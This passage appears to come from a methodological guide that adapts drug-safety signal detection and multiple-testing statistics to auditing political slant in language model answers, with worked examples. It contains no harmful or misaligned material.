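An IC of zero means the group has as many flags as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, approximates the lower end of the 95% interval by subtracting 3.3/√(O + ½) and 2/(O + ½)^1.5 from the IC. For immigration, the lower end is about 0.9.

The last measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), also compares observed with expected counts, but it uses the whole table of topics to estimate how reliable each ratio is.

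### How shrinkage treats a single flag

At the audit's overall rate, a topic with about 700 answers has an expected count of 0.1 flags. If the judge flags one of those answers, the raw ratio is 1/0.1, or 10, more than twice the ratio for immigration. But such a topic has almost a 10% chance of getting at least one flag even if it is no more slanted than the rest. If the audit divided its 500,000 answers evenly among 700 topics and slant had nothing to do with the topic, nearly 70 of them would have a raw ratio of about 10 or more. An auditor who ranked topics by raw ratio would spend weeks investigating these chance results.

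Adding one half to both counts pulls the ratio towards 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. One observed case against 0.1 expected becomes 1.5/0.6, so the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. The IC is then 1.3, with a lower limit of about −2.5, which gives no reason to think the topic is unusual. Shrinkage has much less effect when the counts are larger. With 12 cases observed against 2.88 expected, the ratio falls only from 4.2 to 3.7, and with 100 against 10, it falls from 10 to 9.6.

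The IC adds the same half to every table. The EBGM estimates the right amount of shrinkage from the data, as described in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) and *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025):

1. Give each topic an unknown true ratio λ, and treat its count as a Poisson variable with mean λE.
2. Assume that the values of λ across all the topics come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. Choose the five parameters of the mixture that make the observed counts most likely.
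3. Combine the mixture with each topic's own count to get a probability distribution for its λ.
4. Average the logarithm of λ over that distribution, and raise e to the result. This is the EBGM. The point that λ has only a 5% chance of falling below is called the EB05.

Suppose the fitted mixture puts 90% of topics in an ordinary group, where λ follows a gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate 10 (mean 1), and 10% in a high-slant group, where the shape is 2 and the rate is 0.5 (mean 4). A single flag where 0.1 were expected raises the probability that a topic belongs to the high-slant group from 10% to only 22%, and the topic's EBGM is 1.4. For immigration, 12 flags where 2.88 were expected raise that probability to 93%, and the EBGM is 3.7. The method shrinks the single-flag topic's ratio further than the IC does because high ratios are uncommon in the rest of the table.

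Borrowing information between topics in this way needs a large table. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) regards the method William DuMouchel introduced in 1999 as an example of how to do it well. But it warns that simple versions of empirical Bayes understate uncertainty because they treat the fitted mixture as known exactly. With ten topics, an auditor would estimate five parameters from ten counts, and the IC's fixed half is probably safer. For larger tables, Canida and Ihrie (2017) provide free software in *openEBGM*.

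An auditor should leave some zero counts out of the table. Tan and colleagues distinguish combinations of drug and reaction that happen to have no reports from those that are impossible, such as an injection-site reaction to a drug that people swallow. Similarly, a model that always refuses to discuss elections can't slant an answer about them. If the auditor counts its refusals as answers without slant, the expected counts for every other model on that topic will be too low.

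### Signal thresholds and their purpose

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists the thresholds analysts use most often. The table applies them to the invented audit.

| Measure | Usual threshold for a signal | Result for immigration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 and at least 3 cases | 4.8, with a chi-squared statistic of 27 and 12 cases |
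| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with at least 3 cases | Lower limit of 2.6, with 12 cases |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Lower limit of 0.9 |
| EBGM | EB05 of at least 2 | EB05 of about 1.8, with the mixture above |

Immigration meets the threshold for a signal on three measures and narrowly misses it on the fourth. Such disagreements are common enough that some researchers require a signal to pass every test. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* applies this rule, with a stricter minimum of 3 for the PRR and ROR, and notes that the sizes of the four measures are not directly comparable. Organisations also choose their own cut-offs. *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*, a presentation by the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), gives cut-offs of 2.5 for the EBGM, 1.8 for the EB05 and three reports for established medicines.

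These thresholds are used to choose which reports a limited number of experts read closely, not to mark the point at which a drug becomes dangerous. The MHRA receives over 1,000 reports a week, and its statistical filter removes about 85% of the drug-reaction combinations. Deaths and reactions in children get attention under separate rules, whatever their ratios. An auditor could make a similar exception for answers that give the wrong date for an election.

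The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that a threshold that is too low produces more signals than anyone can investigate, most of them false, while one that is too high delays or prevents the discovery of real harms. According to the guideline, the choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice between measures. It favours a threshold on the lower confidence limit, and advises analysts who want fewer false positives to raise the minimum number of cases, not the minimum ratio. A high minimum ratio hides modest effects, however strong the evidence. For example, 60 flags in 400,000 answers on one topic and 60 in 600,000 on the rest give a PRR of 1.5. The lower limit is 1.05, so the excess is unlikely to be chance, but a minimum PRR of 2 would miss this topic.

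None of the usual thresholds takes account of how many topics the auditor checks, which calls for a separate correction.

### Answers tested and complaints received

A drug-safety database omits patients who had no adverse reaction, so cell b counts reports of other reactions to the same drug. A PRR of 4.8 means that a reaction's share of one drug's reports is 4.8 times its share of all other drugs' reports, but patients taking that drug may have a higher, lower or equal risk of the reaction.

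The number of reports about a drug is a poor measure of its risk. In the US database, reports about the weight-loss drug orlistat rose from 204 in 2006 to 8,374 in 2007, when a version went on sale without prescription. Öğütmen Koç, Sarbay and colleagues (2026), in *Orlistat-Associated Gastrointestinal, Hepatobiliary, Pancreatic, and Anorectal Safety Signals*, think that wider access, consumer awareness and reporting habits explain the rise better than a sustained increase in harm. The database can't settle the question because it has no reliable count of users.

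The auditor in the invented example knows the totals and can therefore calculate rates. The judge flagged 6 in 10,000 immigration answers (95% interval 3.1 to 10.5) and 1.25 in 10,000 of the others (0.95 to 1.6). These rates are more informative than the ratio, which would still be 4.8 if both rates were a thousand times smaller and the problem hardly mattered. The auditor should report the rates first and use the ratio to compare them. Shrinkage remains useful when an audit divides its answers among many small topics, because rates, like ratios, are unreliable when they are based on one flag.

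But knowing the totals does not remove the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.06% of immigration answers and 0.0125% of the rest, it would produce all 72 flags even if no answers were slanted.

Outside auditors who collect complaints have the same problem as drug analysts, because they seldom know how many answers each model gave. Disproportionality analysis can still show that an unusually large share of the complaints about one model or topic are about slant. But that share depends on what else people complain about. Suppose two chatbots give the same number of slanted answers and each receives 20 complaints about slant. The first receives 80 other complaints, while the second receives 980 because it is slow. Slant makes up 20% of complaints about the first chatbot and 2% of those about the second, so the first has a PRR of 10 even though it gave no more slanted answers.

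A developer can get a better measure by dividing complaints by the number of answers it served. This corrects for heavy use, but not for differences in how readily users complain.

### Confounding

Confounding occurs when an outside factor affects both who takes a drug and who has the event. People take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke, so insulin can appear to cause strokes. VigiBase has 167 reports of stroke with insulin, while 114 would be expected from the other drugs. When Fusaroli and colleagues looked only at reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, they found 81 strokes, where 166 would be expected.

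For language models, the outside factor is often the kind of question that users ask. Suppose one model answers questions on a debating website, where 20% of prompts are emotionally charged, and another works in an office assistant, where 2% are. Both slant 1% of their answers to charged prompts and 0.01% of the rest. In 10,000 answers each, the website's model gives about 21 slanted answers and the office model about three, a sevenfold difference even though the models behave identically. Comparing the models only on charged prompts removes the difference. An auditor who gives every model the same prompts avoids the problem, but someone working with complaints has to sort them by type of prompt afterwards, which is possible only if the complaints include the prompts.

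Confounding can also hide an excess. Finasteride, a drug taken mostly by men, has 59 reports of breast cancer against 47 expected, which is not a significant difference. But few men get breast cancer, and among men alone Fusaroli and colleagues found 47 reports where one was expected. Similarly, a model that people use mainly for programming could have a low overall rate of slant because it seldom discusses politics, even if it slanted far more of its political answers than other models did.

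Dividing the data by the wrong factor creates new errors. The cancer drug pembrolizumab can damage the heart, and the full database has 359 reports of heart failure for it, against 152 expected. When the researchers kept only serious reports, there were 261 against 291 expected, so the excess disappeared. Reports of heart failure count as serious, but so do reports about cancer patients, so the restriction removed many minor reports about other drugs and few about pembrolizumab.

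The same could happen to a company that analysed only its urgent complaints. Suppose 40 of 1,000 complaints about a new model concern slant, compared with 100 of 10,000 complaints about older models, so the PRR is 4. Staff mark as urgent every complaint about the new model and every complaint about slant, but only 10% of the other complaints about older models. Among urgent complaints, slant accounts for 4% of those about the new model and 9% of those about the older ones. The PRR falls to about 0.4, and the new model looks less slanted than the older ones.

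### Masking

Venlafaxine, an antidepressant, is associated with rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. A simple analysis of VigiBase shows more reports than expected only from 2010, although the drug had been on sale in the US since the 1990s. Statins, which lower cholesterol, masked the association. They are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it in the database, which raises the number expected for every other drug. At the end of 2003, venlafaxine had 15 reports against an expected 23. After Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports of rhabdomyolysis with statins, it had 14 against an expected 6, and the signal appeared seven years earlier. With data up to the end of 2024, venlafaxine had 274 reports against an expected 71 before the same correction, and 255 against 36 after it.

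A chatbot that draws many complaints about slant could hide slant in other models by raising their expected counts. Suppose a public complaints website has 100,000 entries, of which 5,000 concern slant. One chatbot accounts for 20,000 of the entries and 4,000 of the complaints about slant. A smaller model has 1,000 entries, 40 of them about slant. Its expected count is 1,000 × 5,000 / 100,000 = 50, so the smaller model seems better than average. Without the first chatbot, the expected count is 1,000 × 1,000 / 80,000 = 12.5, and the smaller model has more than three times as many complaints about slant as expected.

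A dominant product also limits how high its own ratio of observed to expected complaints can go. If one chatbot accounts for 80% of all complaints, its expected count is 80% of the complaints about slant. Even if every complaint about slant were about that chatbot, its ratio would be 1/0.8, or 1.25, too low to reach a threshold of 2. The PRR has no such ceiling, because it compares the chatbot only with other products. The MHRA warns that the two kinds of ratio can differ substantially when one product dominates the data, as COVID-19 vaccines did in 2021, when they accounted for about 425,000 of the roughly 489,000 reports it received.

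In a designed audit, masking affects only the comparison, because the smaller model's own rate of slant doesn't depend on which other models the auditor tests.

### Publicity and organised complaints

The 1999 surge in reports linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with autism is an example of notoriety bias, in which people report an event more often because they have heard that a product causes it. VigiBase held only one such report up to 1998. Fusaroli and colleagues found that the publicity also led to some autism reports for other vaccines, which the fraudulent paper had not linked to autism.

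Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 slanted answers a month and one in 10,000 leads to a complaint, so the company receives ten complaints. If a newspaper then publishes an example and readers become 20 times as likely to complain, the company receives 200 complaints the next month, even though the model has not changed. Some users will also start to see slant in neutral answers, and others will complain about competing products. An auditor can compare the dates of complaints with the dates of news stories, but a better test is to give the model the same prompts before and after the coverage. If the share of answers flagged as slanted stays steady while complaints rise, the increase comes from a change in users' behavior rather than in the model's.

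Some surges in reports come from a single organised source. The cancer drug docetaxel has 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, against 101 expected. The same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain, appear together in 95% of them. That combination occurs only six other times in VigiBase. Fusaroli and colleagues think the reports probably came from one court case. Without that cluster, there were 67 reports against 97 expected.

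A political party or advocacy group could ask its supporters to report a chatbot and give them a text to copy. The complaints might be sincere, and even correct, but 800 copies of one complaint are not 800 independent observations. The formulas for confidence intervals assume independence, so counting every copy would push the lower limit past any threshold. Before calculating anything, the auditor should group complaints that share wording, prompts or time of arrival, and count each group once.

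The categories on the complaint form also affect whether an excess is visible. The cancer therapy tisagenlecleucel can increase the risk of infection, but the exact term "respiratory tract infection" had only three reports against two expected. Adding related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis brought the count to 109 against 83 expected. Similarly, users who object to the same one-sided summary might file it under "biased", "inaccurate" or "preachy", and no single category would show an excess. Categories can also be too broad. If "poor answer" covers slant, spelling mistakes and bad arithmetic, the ordinary errors will hide the slant.

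### AI incident reports

Public databases of AI incidents have all of these difficulties, usually with less information than drug regulators get. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help build, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the database's counts depend on how often AI systems cause harm, how much people use them and how likely someone is to report the harm. Because the database relies on media reports, it contains too many prominent cases and too few minor ones.

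They tried to separate these influences for two kinds of incident. For self-driving cars, they could divide incidents by the miles companies report to California's vehicle regulator. Nobody has a comparable figure for deepfakes, so they estimated use from the number of people who bookmarked the main deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of each bookmark every two years. They also adjusted for public attention with data on Google searches. Even so, they conclude that current reporting is not enough to calculate the exact likelihood of harm, and propose that experts use the adjusted figures to judge whether a problem is rare, growing or established.

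For slant, an auditor could measure use by the number of political conversations, if the developer released that number. The larger obstacle is that few nudges would enter an incident database. A journalist may write about a chatbot that praises a dictator, but not about one summary in 10,000 that leaves out an argument. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore very little evidence that a model is free of subtle slant.

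Governments could improve the data by requiring reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. It advises starting with a narrow definition of what to report, because broad definitions in other fields have produced more reports than agencies could use. "Any biased answer" would therefore be too broad, while "a summary of a ballot measure that omits every argument from one side" would be workable, though it would leave out most kinds of slant. A requirement alone may not be enough, since compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions has sometimes been low.

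### Following up a signal

Researchers often treat disproportionality as proof of harm. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, cite evidence that more than two-thirds of authors overinterpret or misinterpret their findings. In drug safety, experts usually read the individual reports next, which can also reveal problems the ratios miss.

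Montelukast, an asthma drug, had 19 reports of abnormal sensitivity to sunlight when 29.5 were expected, so no measure of disproportionality would have raised a signal. But Norén notes that 18 of the 19 reports named montelukast as the only suspect. In three cases the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two it returned when the patient started again. These few detailed cases were better evidence than the overall count.

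An auditor can test a complaint in the same way. If a user complains about an answer on the minimum wage and supplies the conversation, the auditor can run it 100 times as written, then 100 times without the sentence where the user mentions owning a restaurant. Thirty slanted answers with the sentence and none without it would be strong evidence that the sentence triggers the slant, even if nobody else had complained. The test is much less useful for slant that appears at random. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 100 repeats have a 1% chance of producing another slanted answer, so failing to reproduce the slant would not show that the user was wrong.

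## Controlling false discoveries across many topics

The usual signal thresholds do not account for how many groups the auditor compares. Suppose an auditor tests 10 models on 100 topics, and 20 of the 1,000 comparisons have a real excess of slant. Each test has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive. The auditor can expect to find 20 × 0.8 = 16 of the real excesses, along with 980 × 0.05 = 49 false positives from the other 980 comparisons. About three quarters of the 65 findings would be false.

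Each of the 65 has a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real excess. Readers often mistake this for a 5% chance of error, but the chance of error also depends on how few comparisons have a real excess. For the same reason, most of a judge's flags are wrong when slant is rare.

### Two standards for false findings

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the auditor reports only results with p-values of 0.00005 or less. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false finding, to at most 1,000 × 0.00005, or 5%.

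The correction makes real effects much harder to find. It raises the critical value in the formula for comparing two groups from 1.96 to 4.06, so (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.8 becomes (4.06 + 0.84)² = 24. The auditor therefore needs about three times as many answers for 80% power. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 720,000 answers per group instead of 235,000. With the original sample, the auditor would find only about two of the 20 real excesses.

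Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of findings that are false, rather than the chance of making any false finding. They accept that avoiding any false finding matters when one error would make the overall conclusion wrong. They think that in a screening study, where researchers check each finding again, it is enough to keep false findings from overburdening the second stage. If no comparison has a real excess, the two standards are the same, because every finding is false.

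The table applies both standards to the 1,000 comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg figures are approximate, because that method's threshold depends on the data.

| Method | Real excesses found with the original sample | False findings with the original sample | Sample needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction, 5% threshold | 16 | 49 | Original size |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% false discovery rate | about 5 | about 0.6 | about 2 times as large |
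| Bonferroni, 5% family-wise error rate | about 2 | 0.05 | about 3 times as large |

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a limit q for the false discovery rate, such as 5%.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, and give the one in position i a limit of i × q/m.
3. Find the largest p-value that is no higher than its own limit.
4. Report that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

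Benjamini and Hochberg demonstrate their procedure on a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial's researchers had made 15 comparisons of deaths, bleeding and other events, without correcting for how many they made. Nine of the p-values were below 0.05, and the other six ranged from 0.32 to 1. With q at 5%, the limits rise in steps of 0.05/15, or about 0.0033.

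| Position | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | No |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | No |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 | No |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 | No |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 | No |

The procedure reports the first four results. Bonferroni, which applies the limit of 0.0033 to every test, reports only the first three and leaves out the reduction in deaths, one of the trial's main conclusions.

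The limits come from an estimate of how many false findings to expect. If an auditor reports every p-value up to a threshold t, chance will produce at most m × t false findings on average. When t is 0.0095, the estimate is 15 × 0.0095 = 0.14 false findings among four reported, or 3.6%. When t is 0.0459, it is 0.69 among nine, or 7.6%, which exceeds the 5% limit.

A result can exceed its own limit and still be reported if a larger p-value meets its limit. For example, if two tests give p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the auditor reports both because 0.04 is below its limit of 0.05, even though 0.03 is above its limit of 0.025.

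Some drug-safety analysts add this correction to their disproportionality measures. *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* (Wei, Lai and Zheng, 2026) used it alongside the usual thresholds for four measures.

### Searching broad and narrow topics together

An auditor also has to decide how broad a topic should be. Slant on housing policy might be too small to detect in rent control or zoning alone, yet disappear in an average across all economic topics. Testing every level separately adds comparisons, many of which overlap.

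Drug safety has a method for this, the tree-based scan. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers first proposed it in 2003 for tracking deaths from occupational disease and applied it to drugs in 2013. The method uses a tree of diagnoses. In the tree from *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* (Brown, Petronis and colleagues, 2013), for example, circulatory diseases include heart diseases, which include heart valve disorders.

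For political topics, suppose an audit has 500,000 answers and 100 flags, spread over 100 narrow topics with 5,000 answers each. The auditor groups the topics into 25 subjects and the subjects into five broad areas, which makes 130 branches in all. For each branch with more flags than expected, the auditor calculates a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit a higher rate in that branch than the same rate everywhere:

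c × log(c/E) + (C − c) × log[(C − c)/(C − E)]

where c is the number of flags in the branch, E is the number expected from its share of the answers, and C is the total number of flags.

| Branch | Answers | Flags | Expected flags | Log likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | 100,000 | 29 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Housing, within the economy | 20,000 | 15 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Rent control, within housing | 5,000 | 4 | 1 | 2.6 |

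Housing has the highest ratio. To test whether chance could explain it, a computer scatters the 100 flags at random over all the answers and records the highest ratio anywhere on the tree. It does this 9,999 times. The p-value is the rank of the real ratio among all 10,000, divided by 10,000, and here it would be below 0.002. Because the real ratio is compared with the highest ratio from any branch in each random dataset, the p-value accounts for the number of branches and their overlap. Four flags on rent control would be unremarkable, since at least one topic will often have that many by chance.

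Park, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*, tested the method on simulated reports with no real signals. At the 5% level, it raised a false alarm in about 5% of the datasets. Accepting every reporting odds ratio with a lower confidence limit above 1 led to at least one false alarm in practically all of the datasets.

Medicine has standard classifications of disease, but auditors would have to build their own tree of political topics, and people could disagree about whether voter identification belongs under elections or civil rights. Auditors should also scan left-leaning and right-leaning flags separately, because a branch can contain both. A tree of topics will not reveal slant that depends on something other than topic, such as how emotional the prompt is.

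The correction only accounts for chance. *A novel data mining application to detect safety signals*, a study of diabetes drugs, notes that the scan's adjusted p-values are accurate only without confounding. Brown and colleagues found 71 signals for four drugs with the scan and a second method, and an initial review attributed most of them to known reactions or confounding. If a judge wrongly flags more answers about housing than about other subjects, housing will also stand out on the tree.

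### Decoys and a held-out check

An auditor can also estimate how many findings are due to chance by adding decoys, which are made-up groups that cannot have a real effect. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses decoys in JANUS, a procedure for finding the kinds of question a model gets wrong. The paper does not study slant, but an auditor could adapt the procedure to find the kinds of question that get slanted answers.

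JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It splits the questions into a discovery set and a held-out set. In the discovery set, it calculates the difference in error rates between questions with and without each property. It then makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions, so any remaining difference comes from chance.

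Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 8 of 200 decoys have a difference of at least 25 percentage points. Since 4% of decoys pass this threshold, about 0.4 of the 10 real properties would pass by chance alone. The estimated share of false findings is 0.4/6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the selected properties on the held-out set and confirms those whose difference has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

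The first test of JANUS used 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. Some questions were deliberately harder, requiring three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of the harder questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties, five of which involved the longer chain of lookups. It confirmed none of 7 properties on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, and none of 41 on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long texts.

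Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% limit selected the same properties in all three cases, so the decoys had no visible advantage. The decoys also gave weaker protection against false findings. The researchers shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that no property had a real effect, and counted how often each method reported at least one property.

| Data | JANUS, before the held-out check | JANUS, after it | Benjamini-Hochberg, before the check | Benjamini-Hochberg, after it |
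| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it had 41 properties and only 100 decoys. With so few decoys, the largest chance difference among the properties will often exceed the difference for every decoy, which makes the estimated share of false findings zero. In a separate run, raising the number of decoys to 1,000 cut the rate after the check from 8.4% to 3.7%. An auditor who can calculate p-values has little reason to prefer decoys.

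The held-out check helped both methods because the largest of many differences tends to be one that chance has exaggerated. A related analysis of LongBench v2 shows this effect. In the discovery set, 20 of 34 properties had differences in error rate of at least 10 points, but only one stood out from the decoys. Questions with that property, a high density of named entities, had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the held-out set.

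Auditors of language models can easily make this check because they can generate new answers. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, an auditor could draw a fresh sample of the original size for each of the 65 findings and keep those that are significant again in the same direction. This would keep about 13 of the 16 real excesses and about one of the 49 false ones. It takes only 6.5% more answers, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg needs about twice the original sample to find 16. The new sample should use new prompts, and people should check the flags, since a judge that misreads answers on some topic will probably misread the new ones too.

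### Why finding nothing proves little

JANUS confirmed nothing on the two public tests, but it would probably have missed a moderate pattern. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate. When the increase was 5 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it in at most 1% of simulations. At 15 points, JANUS confirmed it in 8.7% of simulations with the settings for the linked tables, 9.7% with those for MuSiQue and 3.8% with those for LongBench v2. JANUS reached 80% power only when the increase was about 37 points with the first two settings and 47 with the third.

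The main reason is the small samples, with at most 80 questions in each half. The held-out rule also requires an observed difference of at least 10 percentage points, so a larger sample would make JANUS more likely to reject a true difference of 5 points. Such a rule would be useless for rare slant, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 on one topic and 20 in 10,000 on another differ by only 0.19 points. The auditor would have to set the minimum as a ratio or as a much smaller difference.

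JANUS is also limited to finding the patterns on its list, so an auditor who finds nothing should report which properties the audit tested and the smallest effect it could have detected.

### When related topics share their errors

Tests on related topics are rarely independent. If an auditor compares ten models' answers on rent control with the same baseline sample, and that sample happens to contain unusually few slanted answers, all ten models will look more slanted than they are.

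In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in biological data. They created datasets with no real effects and applied Benjamini-Hochberg, usually with a 5% limit. In most experiments, over 95% of the datasets produced no findings, as intended. But when the measurements were strongly correlated, the datasets that did produce false findings sometimes produced a great many. For example, up to 85% of about 65 substances measured in urine could appear to differ between two random groups.

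When tests are correlated, a single unlucky sample could make 40 topics show slant even if none of them has any. Kanduri and colleagues suggest shuffling the group labels and repeating the analysis to see how often chance produces as many findings. An auditor comparing two models on the same prompts could decide at random, for each prompt, whether to swap the two models' answers, and then rerun the tests on every topic.

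They recommend a stricter version, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, as a compromise. It still produced large batches of false findings, but they were rarer and smaller. With 1,000 tests, it divides every p-value limit by about 7.5, so it also misses more real effects.

### Fixing the comparisons in advance

All these corrections assume that the auditor chose the comparisons without looking at the results. Suppose an auditor reads the flagged answers, notices that several concern rent control, and then tests rent control on the same answers. The test might give a p-value of 0.01, but that doesn't account for the other topics the auditor could have noticed and tested instead. Repantis and colleagues therefore require that any errors used to suggest a property come from questions outside both the discovery and held-out sets.

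The auditor also has to fix the number of tests. If the auditor splits the 1,000 comparisons into ten reports, one for each model, and applies Bonferroni within each, every report has up to a 5% chance of containing a false finding. If the reports are independent, the chance that at least one contains a false finding is up to 40%.

Benjamini-Hochberg has a different weakness, which is that adding easy findings loosens the limits for the rest. With 1,000 comparisons and q at 10%, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0001. If the auditor adds 30 topics on which the models are already known to be slanted, the smallest p-value from the original comparisons moves to position 31, where the limit is 0.003, about 30 times looser. The false discovery rate for the whole list would still be at most 10%, but most of the findings outside those 30 topics could be false.

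An auditor can prevent these problems by publishing the topics, models, definition of slant, judge and statistical correction before collecting answers. The choice of judge matters because trying different judge models and prompts can produce a false difference for most hypotheses, as Baumann and colleagues found. Unplanned findings can still be useful, but the auditor should label them as unplanned and test them on new answers.

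### Weighing false findings against missed ones

Stricter corrections miss more real effects. In one of Park and colleagues' simulations, 3% of the possible reactions to a drug were real, and patients reported them 1.2 to 4 times as often as expected. The tree-based scan found 11% of the real reactions, and 96% of its signals were correct. Accepting every reporting odds ratio with a lower limit above 1 found 52%, but only 16% of those signals were correct.

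The better choice depends on what the auditor does with the findings. In the example with 1,000 comparisons and no correction, the auditor has to check 65 findings to identify 16 real ones, or about four checks for each. If a check takes an afternoon and the slant affects millions of people, finding it is well worth four afternoons. But if the auditor publishes the list without checking it, 49 of the accusations will be false.

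Lo Re, Newcomb and colleagues (2025) chose a loose threshold for this reason in *High‐Throughput Screening Using the Self‐Controlled Tree‐Based Scan Statistic*. They tested hundreds of drugs individually for links to severe liver injury and classed any with an adjusted p-value below 0.3 as a possible lead for later studies. Among 450 drugs taken by patients without earlier liver disease, ten met that threshold. One was ethambutol, an antibiotic already known to harm the liver, which a 5% threshold would have missed because its p-value was 0.275. All six of its cases fell within the period of interest, when 2.4 would be expected.

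A developer looking for problems to fix could reasonably use a similarly loose threshold, since a false lead wastes only some staff time. An outside group that plans to publicly name a company should use a strict one and confirm each finding on new answers before doing so.

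## Monitoring over time and correcting for systematic error

An auditor who tests one model repeatedly over many months has much the same problem as one who tests many topics, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. If each of twelve monthly tests at the 5% level uses all the data collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%. That is lower than the 46% for tests on separate data, because successive tests share most of their answers. The chance keeps rising for as long as the testing continues. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who checks an ordinary p-value continuously is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

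Many auditors might, without thinking, collect a batch of results, test it, and collect another batch if the result is not significant. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compared this routine with its own method. The routine was occasionally faster at finding real unfairness, but only with a false-positive rate above 50%.

### The maximized sequential probability ratio test

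Vaccine-safety researchers in the US developed a test for weekly checks of health records, the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the version for counts of rare events. Applied to slant, it has four steps:

1. Calculate the expected count μ, which is the number of answers so far multiplied by the baseline rate of flags.
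2. Count the flags so far, c.
3. Calculate how much better a raised rate explains the count than the baseline rate does.
4. Stop and report a signal if the result reaches a critical value fixed in advance. Stop without a signal if μ reaches a limit, also fixed in advance.

For the third step, suppose the true rate is R times the baseline. The probability of seeing c flags is then e^((1 − R)μ) × R^c times what it would be at the baseline rate. In an older test from the 1940s, the analyst had to choose R beforehand. MaxSPRT uses the value that fits the data best, c/μ. Substituting this and taking the logarithm gives the log likelihood ratio:

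LLR = (μ − c) + c × log(c/μ)

If c is no higher than μ, the LLR is zero, because the test looks only for increases.

Suppose the old version of a model had 1 flag in 10,000 answers, and an auditor collects 10,000 answers a month from the new version for ten months. At the old rate, the auditor expects one flag a month, or 10 in total. Kulldorff and Silva give a critical value of 3.468 for a limit of 10 expected flags.

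| Month | Flags this month | Total flags | Expected total | LLR | Total needed for a signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.22 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.16 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2.30 | 11 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 2.67 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 3.86 | 14 |

The test signals in month 6. An uncorrected test would have signalled in month 4, when the p-value for nine flags against four expected was 0.02. But over ten months, the uncorrected test would raise a false alarm for about 11% of models that had not changed. MaxSPRT keeps this below 5%. (It is well below 5% here, because the critical value allows for a check after every flag. An auditor who checks monthly could simulate many ten-month records with no increase and use the LLR that only 5% of them ever exceed.)

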